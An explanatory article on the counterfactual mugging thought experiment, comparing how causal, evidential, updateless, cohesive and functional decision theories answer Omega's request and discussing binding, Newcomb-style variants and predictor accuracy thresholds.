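# Counterfactual Mugging: Updateless Choice and Regret

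## The case and what it stipulates

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and knows. The name and the standard version come from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Omega, an imaginary being that can work out what a person would do even in situations that never arise, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent is one that would pay the $100 on tails. The question is whether the agent should pay, even though paying now brings it nothing.

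Updateless decision theory recommends paying, because it has the agent follow the plan that looked best before the coin toss. Causal and evidential decision theory, applied after the coin has landed, recommend keeping the money. Nesov grants that paying looks absurd to the agent at that point, since the $10,000 will never arrive, but he then asks how the deal looked before the toss.

The coin can land heads or tails, each with probability one half. Each outcome, together with everything that follows from it, is a branch. The agent affects what happens only through its policy, a rule that fixes in advance what it does in each situation it might observe. The agent has a choice only on tails, when Omega asks for $100, so there are two policies to compare. A payer hands over the money, and a refuser keeps it.

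| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuser | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each figure in the last column is the sum of the results in the two branches, each multiplied by its probability. For the payer this is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. Decision theorists usually use utilities, numbers for how much the agent values each result, and call the total expected utility, but dollars are good enough here. The payer's advantage would be smaller for an agent that cares less about each further dollar, but it would disappear only if the agent minded losing $100 at least as much as it would enjoy gaining $10,000.

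The sum uses the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before taking a given observation into account. By the time Omega asks for the $100, the agent has learned that the coin landed tails. The ordinary response to evidence is updating, which means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. Updating here lowers the probability of heads from one half to zero, so the same sum comes to −$100 for the payer and still $0 for the refuser. The payer is therefore ahead by $4,950 ex ante, using the information available before the toss, while the refuser is ahead by $100 ex post, using the information available afterwards.

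Both calculations are correct, and the prior need not be very exact. At these stakes, paying would have an expected gain of one dollar before the flip even if heads had only a 1% chance. The certainty of tails reverses the ranking, and the dispute is over whether an agent standing in front of Omega should take that certainty into account.

### What the conditions exclude

Readers of a story like this tend to look for loopholes. Nesov's conditions rule out the obvious ones, so any remaining reason to refuse has to do with the choice itself.

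Omega is absolutely honest, and the agent knows this. Without that condition, the agent would be hearing an improbable story from a stranger asking for money, and could refuse without a theory to justify it. Commenters under Nesov's post soon tested the condition. One replaced the $100 payment with the murder of fifteen people. Another replied that, at such stakes, an agent who seems to be meeting Omega has more probably gone insane, which may well be true. Someone else called this a dodge and asked what the agent should do if it is sane, which the original case already assumes.

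Omega's prediction matters on heads, when Omega has to establish what the agent would have done had the coin landed tails. On tails, Omega asks payers and refusers alike for the money and doesn't announce a prediction, so either answer is consistent with the story. This answers another commenter, who thought the choice was a kind of trick because, if Omega had calculated that he would pay, he could not refuse without making Omega wrong.

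Paying also has no side effects, and the agent will never meet Omega again. If there were further rounds, $100 spent today might secure $10,000 next week, and paying could be defended as an ordinary investment. An example from the comments shows how easily such motives can enter. A lottery has printed a hundred tickets at $100 each, with one prize of $10,000, and after ninety-eight losers only two remain. A man is out when the sellers call, so his neighbour and best friend Bob buys one of the two for him. It loses, and Bob would like his $100 back. Two readers thought that the man owes it. Others pointed out that he has a friendship to look after and would want Bob to do the same favour again. It was also unclear whether Bob, had the ticket won, would have made the prize depend on the man's willingness to cover a loss. In Omega's offer the prize does depend on the agent's willingness to pay,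 and the agent has no other reason to pay.

An agent that had heard of the deal before the toss could have bound itself, that is, irrevocably committed itself in advance to a later course of action. For example, it could have signed a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega, which would make paying $100 cheaper even on tails. In Nesov's case the agent learns of the deal only after the coin has landed, so it has no contract, and only what he calls its "ritual of cognition" determines whether it pays. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about prediction, argues that an agent that has bound itself makes no decision when the moment comes and only carries out a plan. A case in which the agent had bound itself would therefore reveal little about how to decide on tails.

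The last condition, given in a postscript, concerns the coin. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs, each in its own world. If the toss were such an event, an agent who saw tails could reason that paying $100 secures $10,000 for a real counterpart in a world where the coin landed heads. Nesov rules this out by making the coin deterministic, so that it lands tails in all but a negligible share of worlds, and by having the agent disregard the rest. Because the coin was always going to land tails, the probability of one half describes the agent's ignorance before the toss, not a propensity of the coin. Later variants go further and replace the coin with a mathematical fact that the agent has not worked out.

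These conditions specify what the agent believes once it meets Omega, but not what it should have believed beforehand about the beings it might meet. A commenter exploited this gap by inventing No-mega, who is just as trustworthy and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. The payer then expects $4,950 × (1 − p) and the refuser $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33 percent. (The commenter who did this calculation got 9/29, or 31 percent, because they entered the payment as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) Defenders of paying answered that Omega is a given in the case, while there is no comparable reason to expect No-mega. That is a fair reading of the case, but it means that the advice to pay depends on the agent's prior.

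### Newcomb's problem and its relatives

Counterfactual mugging is one of several puzzles in which an agent's payoff depends on a prediction of its choice. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed in print in 1969. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem*, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with 99 percent accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent cannot change the contents now, which is a reason to take both, but people who take only the opaque box do far better. In a lower-stakes version from a University of Notre Dame handout, the student watches several thousand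 trials in which one-boxers always leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $10. Omega was already the predictor in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a post that Nesov lists as related to his own.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. Under the usual rule, the predictor puts the million in the large box if it expects that the agent, on seeing it there, would leave the $1,000 behind. Because the agent can respond to what it sees, it has more policies available. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* lists four: take only the large box whatever it holds, take both boxes whatever the large one holds, take only the large box just when it holds the million, or take only the large box just when it is empty. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) use the term "policy selection" for choosing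 among such rules, as opposed to choosing a single act after the observation.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) devotes a section to Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller will die in the desert unless a passing driver takes him to town. He can pay her only on arrival, she can't force him to pay, and she is very good at predicting whether he will. She takes him only if she expects him to pay. Once in town, he has already been rescued and would be richer if he kept his money, but if the driver predicts that he would keep it, she leaves him in the desert.

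In each of these puzzles, an agent who makes the sacrifice also collects the reward, provided the predictor has read the agent correctly. The one-boxer finds a million dollars in the box, the agent who sees the million and leaves the $1,000 takes the million home, and the hitchhiker who pays has already been rescued. In counterfactual mugging, however, the agent who hands Omega the $100 already knows that the coin landed tails and that it will not receive the prize. *Two Types of Updatelessness* divides cases by this difference. In "all-upside" cases, the agent does better, by its own estimate at the moment of choice, if it chooses from the standpoint of its earlier self. In "mixed-upside" cases, which include counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist.

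### Precursors

The transparent version looks much more like Omega's request when the agent sees that the large box is empty. If the agent still leaves the $1,000, it gets nothing. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), a book about choice and ethics in a mechanical universe, examined a variant of Newcomb's problem that includes this case three years before Nesov's post. Drescher later explained in a LessWrong comment that his variant involves two simulations of the agent, and that he had argued for forfeiting the $1,000 even when the large box is empty.

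He also noted that in both scenarios the agent gives up a small sum for the sake of a larger one that it would have received had a random event turned out differently, and that it knows the event did not turn out that way. Both arguments use the original probabilities of the toss, without updating, and both authors remark that the sacrifice is easier to justify if the coin is a quantum one. The scenarios differ in that Nesov uses only one simulation and tells the agent how the coin landed, whereas Drescher's agent has to deduce it. Drescher thought Nesov's version clearer and its analysis more formal than his own. On this account, the central idea was in print by 2006, and Nesov gave it the simpler form that people now discuss.

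Another precursor is harder to document, because its attribution rests on a comment under Nesov's post. The commenter credits the same idea to Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, and quotes what is presented as a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. In the quoted passage, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. He may give the beggar a penny. The god gives him a gold coin if and only if he would have given a penny to a beggar met in the god's place. The commenter wrote that Korff "reinvents" counterfactual mugging, but if the date is right, the report came two years before Nesov's post.

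Korff's story lacks an important condition of Nesov's, that the offer never recurs. The traveller is on the road every day, so a habit of giving pennies could earn him gold within the week. But the rule Korff applied does not depend on repetition. As Easwaran described it, the rule is to plan all future decisions to maximise expected utility as it stands now, and then keep to the plan. Easwaran found it very odd to give away a penny so that a counterpart who meets a god might receive gold, but allowed that giving seems the best plan before one knows whom one will meet.

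## How each theory calculates the choice

An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory treats Omega's request like any other choice. It updates on its observation that the coin landed tails, then chooses the act with the higher expected utility.

The two theories disagree about how an act bears on the probabilities. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes them as one formula with a gap in it:

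EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds, which are complete ways for everything to turn out. The agent values world w at u(w), and cr(w : a) is its credence, or degree of belief, in w given act a. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of w given that the agent performs a. CDT uses imaging, which moves the probability of each world to the most similar world in which the agent performs a, so anything the act does not cause keeps its earlier probability.

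After tails both readings give the ex post figures, −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. In the causal calculation this is because paying causes nothing except the loss of $100, and in the evidential one because the agent is $100 poorer in every tails world where it pays and no poorer in any where it refuses. Both theories therefore say to refuse, and the old LessWrong wiki's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* lists the same two verdicts. (They assume that the agent is the one Omega is really asking, and not a simulation that Omega runs to make its prediction.)

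As an exception, an EDT agent pays Omega if it is already certain that it will. A conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero, so the agent cannot evaluate refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent leave out of the comparison any act it is certain it won't take, and they credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with observing that an EDT agent with extreme enough priors will do anything at all. This doesn't support paying, since an agent certain that it will burn the $100 would burn it for the same reason.

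### Why a one-boxer still refuses

EDT's refusal can look inconsistent, because an EDT agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, where it also can't influence the money. It takes one box because leaving the other box's $1,000 behind is strong evidence that the million is there. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, an agent who takes one box can expect $990,000, and an agent who takes both can expect $11,000, the sure $1,000 plus a 1 percent chance of the million.

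Handing Omega $100 is strong evidence that the agent is a payer, and hence that Omega would have predicted payment and given it $10,000 had the coin landed heads. An EDT agent can accept this and still refuse, because it knows the coin landed tails. Given tails, the probability of receiving $10,000 is zero whether or not the agent pays, so paying lowers its expected wealth by $100.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how an observation can stop an act from being evidence about a prediction. It draws each problem as a graph whose arrows stand for influence. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the act is evidence about the rule that produced it, and therefore about the prediction and the payoff. In the transparent version, the agent already knows the prediction, so its act gives no further evidence about it. Conditioning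 on the observation blocks the path between the act and the prediction, and the EDT agent takes both boxes.

Their examples do not include counterfactual mugging, where the connection between act and payoff fails at a later step. An agent who sees tails has not seen any prediction, so its act is still evidence about what Omega would have predicted. However, once the coin has landed tails, the payoff no longer depends on that prediction.

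An EDT agent's choice therefore depends on when it sees the coin. If Omega had asked for a binding yes or no before revealing the coin, the agent would have given heads a probability of one half, treated its own yes as evidence of a favourable prediction, and agreed to pay, for an expected gain of $4,950. An EDT agent that knew of the offer in advance would thus have a motive to avoid seeing the coin, since it would do better without that information. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would likewise pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb's problem. They count this against the theory, since economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off.

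### The world as a program

Updateless decision theory began with *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post by LessWrong contributor Wei Dai (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S. S receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sense data, and must choose which output Y to return.

Dai also treats the rest of the world as a program that runs S as a subroutine. To work out what would follow if S returned Y on input X, S considers how the world program would run if every call to S with that input returned Y. A predictor may use a different program, S′, that always gives the same answers as S. Choosing an output for S then also determines the output of S′, although no signal passes between them.

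The agent may not know which program describes its world, so Dai gives it a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways in which they might run. In the simplest case this comes down to a fixed weight for each program and a value for each possible run. When S receives an input X, it does the following:

1. It takes each possible output Y in turn.
2. It estimates how the programs on its list would run if S returned Y on input X.
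3. It averages the utilities of those runs, using the weights it started with.
4. It returns the output with the highest average.

For the second step, S relies on what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to claims about what programs do. Dai lists building this subroutine as an open problem, along with translating a person's preferences into preferences about programs.

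He then applies the procedure to counterfactual mugging with a short program. In his version heads is the outcome in which Omega asks for money. With the labels exchanged, it runs:

```
world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is tails:
        if S("tails") is "pay":
            balance = balance - 100
    if coin is heads:
        if Omega_predict(S, "tails") is "pay":
            balance = balance + 10000
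```

The agent wants to maximise the average of the final balances of world(tails) and world(heads). It receives the input "tails" and first evaluates "pay". The tails run ends with $0. In the heads run, an accurate Omega_predict also arrives at "pay", so the balance is $10,100 and the average is $5,050. If S returns "refuse", both runs end with the original $100, so the average is $100. S therefore returns "pay", which is better by $4,950, the same advantage as in the comparison made before the toss.

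S uses the input "tails" in this calculation only to identify which of its possible calls it is answering. It keeps the weight of world(heads) at one half throughout. If a programmer added a conditioning step, S would reduce that weight to zero, raise the weight of world(tails) to one, and then run the same search. With this single change to Dai's agent, paying would yield $0 and refusing $100, so S would refuse instead of paying.

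The agent can still respond to evidence. S can leave out any program that neither calls it with input X nor depends logically on its answer, because such a program contributes the same amount whatever S returns. In everyday life, the possibilities an agent has ruled out seldom contain anyone predicting what it will do now, so leaving them out usually leads to the same choice as updating. S has to keep the heads run of Omega's program because the predictor's answer there depends on S("tails").

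Dai's second example shows that an updateless agent can still learn from what it observes. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw S takes the list of balls drawn so far as input and states a probability that the next ball will be red. S earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. S assigns fixed weights to all the possible orders of drawing and never revises them, but its answer to a given list affects its score only in the orders that begin with that list. The best answer is therefore 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same probabilities a Bayesian would reach by updating.

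### What the 2010 revision repaired

In February 2010, Dai published a correction to the original procedure, now known as UDT1. UDT1 chooses an output for each input separately, when it receives that input. According to LessWrong's *updateless decision theory*, this can lead to coordination failures.

Suppose two copies of an agent share the same goal but receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. The better option for each copy depends on what the other chooses, and nothing in the problem favours either letter. If both break the tie alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. One could give the agent a mathematical intuition that already assigns the right probabilities to the other copy's choice, but then whoever wrote the intuition would have coordinated the choices in advance.

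The revised procedure, UDT1.1, evaluates complete lists of answers. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the difference compactly. In UDT1 the agent calculates, for the input X that it has received and each output Y,

EU(Y on X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Here E is a combined record of how all the programs run, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that record if the agent returns Y on X. In UDT1.1 it calculates instead

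EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where f is a mapping that assigns an output to every possible input. The agent finds the best mapping, f\*, and only then looks up f\*(X), its answer to the input in front of it. No input enters the search itself, so the agent could complete the search before observing anything.

The two copies have four possible mappings. Two give the same letter to both inputs and earn nothing, while the other two earn $10 for each copy. The agent still faces a tie between "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2", but it can now break the tie alphabetically without harm, because both copies run the same search, arrive at the same mapping, and read different letters from it.

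Dai's 2010 revision of UDT1 does not change the choice in counterfactual mugging. The agent has a choice only on the input "tails", so choosing the best output for that input gives the same result as choosing the best mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent using UDT1 already pays. The revision fixed how an agent coordinates its answers to different inputs, while the decision not to update was part of the theory from the start.

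### Cohesive decision theory

The philosopher Christopher Meacham published a closely related rule in the same year, under which an agent should choose the act it would have wanted to bind itself to. Some philosophers excuse standard decision theory for bad results that befall only agents who cannot bind themselves. In reply, Meacham wanted to show that another rule could avoid those results without any binding.

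Meacham defines a decision problem as an agent's current credences, its current utilities and the acts available to it. A comprehensive strategy assigns one of the available acts to every possible decision problem. He then defines the cohesive expected utility of a comprehensive strategy CS:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

The sum again runs over possible worlds. The agent's initial utility for world w is iu(w), and its initial credence in w, given that it acts in accordance with the strategy, is ic(w : CS). Under cohesive decision theory, the agent should find a strategy with the highest total and perform the act that this strategy assigns to the problem at hand. As in standard decision theory, reading the colon as conditional probability gives an evidential version, and reading it as imaging gives a causal one.

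A cohesive agent facing Omega's request compares two strategies that differ only in whether an agent who is certain of tails pays $100 or keeps it. If the agent's initial credence in heads was one half, the paying strategy has an expected advantage of $4,950, so the agent pays. Seeing tails still matters because it determines which decision problem the agent is in. Meacham makes this point in reply to the suspicion that a cohesive agent ignores what it has learned. The agent's current credences do not affect how it ranks strategies, but a strategy can assign different acts to agents with different credences.

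If the coin lands heads, nobody asks the agent for money, so its actual behaviour fits both the strategy of paying and the strategy of refusing. To distinguish payers from refusers on heads, the proposition CS has to cover what the agent would do in problems it never meets. The evidential version of the cohesive rule then recommends paying. The causal version recommends paying only if the agent's disposition to pay is among the causes of Omega's prediction. Meacham describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor finishes her work before the agent is born, and in which a causal decision theorist would take both boxes even with the power to bind herself. If Omega had likewise settled its prediction before the agent existed, the causal version would recommend refusing.

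Meacham also offers a variant for readers who think a decision rule should refer only to the agent's present state of mind. It replaces the initial utilities with current ones, and the initial credences with an average over what the agent now thinks those credences may have been. Both versions give the same answer for an agent that remembers having put heads at one half and whose values have not changed. It is harder to say which credences should count as initial, and Meacham is uncomfortable with taking them to be literally the first ones the agent had.

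### Does functional decision theory drop the update?

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both display 7336, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an agent's act and an accurate prediction of that act both depend on the output of the agent's decision function. As in Dai's theory, an FDT agent imagines how everything that depends on this function would change if its output were different.

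Whether it also shares the refusal to update is less obvious, since the paper does not discuss counterfactual mugging. The best evidence is in its equations. A CDT agent with observation x evaluates an act a by

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

where V is the value of the outcome and "do" means setting a variable from outside while leaving its causes alone. An FDT agent evaluates the same act by

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

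where P is the agent's probability distribution and G is a graph of what depends on what. The observation has moved. In the CDT formula it is a condition that rules out worlds, whereas in the FDT formula it only picks out which output of the function the agent is setting, much as the input "tails" does in Dai's program. If Omega's request is the observation and P still gives heads a probability of one half, setting the output to "pay" is worth $4,950 and setting it to "refuse" is worth nothing.

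That result depends on P not having already been updated on tails. The paper is slightly inconsistent about this. In a general passage, Yudkowsky and Soares allow an agent's model of the world to be a distribution updated on its observations, and one of their formulas for the transparent Newcomb's problem still conditions on the box being full. But their arithmetic uses a distribution that has not been updated this way. An FDT agent that sees a full box values one-boxing at about $990,000, because its calculation includes a 1 percent chance that the predictor erred and the box is empty. An agent that had updated on seeing a full box would not include that possibility.

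In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail cases, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 percent of the time. An agent whose policy is to pay loses $1,000 every time. One whose policy is to refuse loses $900 on average (0.09 percent of $1,000,000). Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. At any error rate above 0.1 percent, refusing loses more on average, so the agent pays. An agent that had updated on the letter would pay at any error rate, because it would be comparing a certain loss of $1,000 with a certain loss of $1,000,000.

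This is the same kind of sacrifice as paying Omega on tails, but much larger. It is hard to see how someone could accept the paper's advice about the letter and still refuse Omega because the coin has landed. By contrast, timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier theory, seems to have no defined answer for the one-time case, according to the wiki entry.

In the 2017 equation, the agent chooses one output at a time, as in UDT1. Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy, but that as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Dai's example of the two copies is one such problem.

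The theories still differ on how to imagine a function giving an output that it does not actually give. FDT needs a graph of logical dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows how to derive one from observation and experiment. According to LessWrong, Soares has said that Dai does not endorse this use of graphs and hopes for an approach closer to evidential conditioning. This disagreement does not affect the choice in counterfactual mugging, because Omega's prediction matches the agent's policy by stipulation.

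### Two changes, both necessary

Updateless theories evaluate decision rules instead of decisions, and they do not condition on the agent's observations. CDT and EDT differ from them on both points, so it is easy to credit the wrong difference with the decision to pay. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two using graphs with one node for the agent's decision, which is the act it performs, and another for its decision rule, which fixes how the decision responds to what the agent observes. They argue that an agent needs both changes to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act.

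Suppose an agent facing counterfactual mugging makes only one of these changes, evaluating rules but still conditioning on tails. The rule "pay when asked" bears on Omega's prediction, but the prediction matters only on heads, which the agent has ruled out. The agent therefore values the rule at −$100 and refuses to pay. MacDermott and colleagues say it is difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observations gains anything by choosing a rule rather than an act.

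Suppose the agent stops conditioning on tails but still evaluates acts. In a causal calculation, heads again has a probability of one half, but the act of handing over $100 has no effect on Omega's prediction, so paying costs an expected $50 and gains nothing. An evidential calculation still gives −$100, because the agent can pay only on tails, so conditioning on paying also means conditioning on tails.

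Agents either condition (MacDermott and colleagues call these "updateful") or do not, and each kind can calculate evidentially, causally or functionally, which gives six theories. The table shows their verdicts on two problems from the paper, and its last column shows what the same formulas imply for counterfactual mugging. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and a copy with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

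| Theory | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| CDT | Both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Defect | Pay |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

An agent refuses under all three theories that condition on tails and pays under the three that do not. For updateless CDT, this assumes that Omega bases its prediction on the agent's rule as it physically exists, so that the rule is a cause of the prediction. The choice therefore does not depend on the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory, or on FDT's notion of dependence, and anyone who rejects paying has to defend conditioning on the coin. FDT's notion does matter in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where updateless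 CDT defects because changing one copy's rule does not physically change the other's.

The table also shows that updateless EDT pays Omega, so distrusting FDT is not enough reason to refuse. A reader may distrust FDT because nobody can yet say how to discover the logical dependencies it relies on. Updateless EDT needs only ordinary probabilities, including probabilities about which rule the agent follows, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

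### How accurate Omega has to be

Nesov assumes that Omega never errs, while Dai allows for a less reliable Omega. In Dai's program, the agent pays if returning "pay" increases the probability of a "pay" prediction by a "sufficiently large margin". He does not calculate the margin, but it follows from the payoffs.

Let h be the probability of heads, R the prize and C the payment. Suppose that Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whether the agent is a payer or a refuser. A payer receives the prize on heads if Omega reads it correctly, and loses the payment on tails:

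Payer: hqR − (1 − h)C

A refuser never loses anything, and on heads it receives the prize if Omega mistakes it for a payer:

Refuser: h(1 − q)R

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the condition under which the payer's policy is better:

h(2q − 1)R > (1 − h)C

The factor 2q − 1 is the difference between q, a payer's chance of winning the prize on heads, and 1 − q, a refuser's chance. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that guesses at random. With the standard numbers, the condition becomes 0.5 × (2q − 1) × $10,000 > 0.5 × $100, so 2q − 1 must exceed 0.01 and q must exceed 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

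Solving for q in general gives q > ½ + (1 − h)C / (2hR). The threshold is low in Nesov's case because the prize is a hundred times the payment, and it rises quickly when the terms are less generous:

| Probability of heads | Prize | Payment | Paying is the better policy if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $100 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | $10,000 | $100 | 0.545 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $100 | 0.995 |
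| 0.5 | $200 | $100 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | $100 | $100 | No value of q |

Newcomb's problem has a threshold of the same form. An EDT agent takes one box if (2q − 1) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, if q is above 0.5005. But in counterfactual mugging, an EDT agent that has seen tails refuses to pay Omega no matter how accurate the predictor is or how large the prize is. Updating replaces h with zero, which makes the left side of the condition for paying zero.

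A single accuracy figure can mislead if Omega predicts payers and refusers with different accuracy. Let a be the probability that it predicts payment from a payer, and b the probability that it wrongly predicts payment from a refuser. Then a − b replaces 2q − 1, and with the standard numbers, paying is the better policy only if a − b exceeds one percentage point, the margin that Dai left open. Suppose 99 people in 100 are refusers and Omega predicts refusal every time. It is right about 99 percent of people, but a and b are both zero. A payer would never receive the prize and would lose $50 on average, so even an updateless agent should keep its money. A long record of correct predictions is therefore a reason to pay only if it includes payers whom Omega predicted would pay.

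## Whether a commitment never made can bind

Suppose Omega had explained the deal before tossing the coin and had let the agent bind itself to pay. An EDT agent would do so, and so would a CDT agent, because binding itself would cause Omega to predict payment. Either would gain $4,950 in expectation and would give up any smaller sum for the chance. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, treats the matching claim about Newcomb's problem as uncontroversial, even though he thinks nobody can rationally decide to take one box when the time comes to choose.

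Nesov's agent never had the chance to commit in advance. Under updateless theories, the commitment it would have made still determines what it should do now. Defenders of CDT and EDT can agree that the agent would have committed, but deny that a commitment it never made gives it a reason to pay.

### Satan's Apple

Philosophers were already arguing about the harm of being unable to commit when Nesov wrote his post. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), published in *Mind* in 2004, describes six puzzles about decisions that involve infinities. In one of them, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and has offered her every piece by the end of the second minute. Each piece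 is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth one unit. She can safely accept any finite number of pieces, but if she accepts infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of ten units.

Eve considers the first piece. Taking it cannot turn a finite total into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off by half a unit if she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece. She therefore accepts them all and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9, nine units worse off than if she had refused everything, and she could have foreseen this from the start. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly all of the apple and stay in the garden. (Stopping after a hundred and one would be slightly better still, so there is no best place to stop and she has to settle for one that is good enough.)

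Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne do not blame decision theory for this. In a passage that Meacham quotes, they write that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". On their view, Eve's choices are rational, but she is unlucky to lack a useful ability. Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle: if a theory of decision has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory.

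Binding here means having an extra option, such as a contract or a locked door, rather than a strong will. Meacham points out that willpower alone would not help an agent that always follows standard decision theory. If the agent plans only what the theory recommends at each step, it gets the same result as a weak-willed agent, and if it carried out any other plan, it would no longer be following the theory.

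The Binding Principle gives CDT and EDT an excuse for refusing to pay Omega. Before the toss, refusing looks $4,950 worse in expectation than paying, but an agent able to bind itself to pay then would have avoided that loss. The excuse works better for EDT than for CDT. If Omega had made its prediction before the agent was born, as in Meacham's variant of Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would refuse to sign a binding contract even if offered one, so its defenders could not attribute the loss to its inability to bind itself.

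Satan's Apple also differs from Omega's request in what the excuse has to cover, because Eve really is expelled. An agent who refuses Omega on tails keeps $100 that a payer would have lost, and the only loss is in an expectation that it no longer holds. A betting case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius also involves an actual loss, although the trouble comes from an observation. The Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose the bet. An EDT agent prefers the Red Sox either way, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to be down $7 at the end. Had it bound itself to the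 Yankees before hearing the predictor, it could have expected to be up $7. The failure to bind costs the agent money it would actually have had, so a critic of EDT doesn't need a view about what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way.

### Meacham's reply

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because making binding available adds options, which creates a different problem. If critics object that a theory leads Eve to disaster, saying that she would have been fine in some other situation does not answer them.

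Meacham compares this with an earlier attempt to rescue CDT. In Death in Damascus, a man must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death, an excellent predictor, is probably waiting in whichever city the man chooses. Under CDT, any inclination towards one city is a reason to go to the other. Some philosophers replied that the trouble disappears if the man can toss a coin whose result Death cannot foresee. Meacham agrees that such a coin would be useful, since it would raise the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. Omniscience would be useful too, but that doesn't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it.

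Meacham is inclined to accept a weaker principle, that it would be unfair to hold a bad result against any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But some rules do avoid it. His own cohesive decision theory, which has an agent do what it would have bound itself to do, permits Eve to stop in time. He concludes only that the disasters count against standard theory, and allows that it may still be the best theory overall.

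His rule also has awkward results. An alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the local bar if she went and did not drink, but she believes that once there she would start drinking. Under the cohesive rule, she should go, because her best strategy is to go and not drink. Under EDT, she should stay at home, which looks like much better advice. The cohesive rule evaluates strategies on the assumption that the agent keeps to them, which the alcoholic has reason to doubt.

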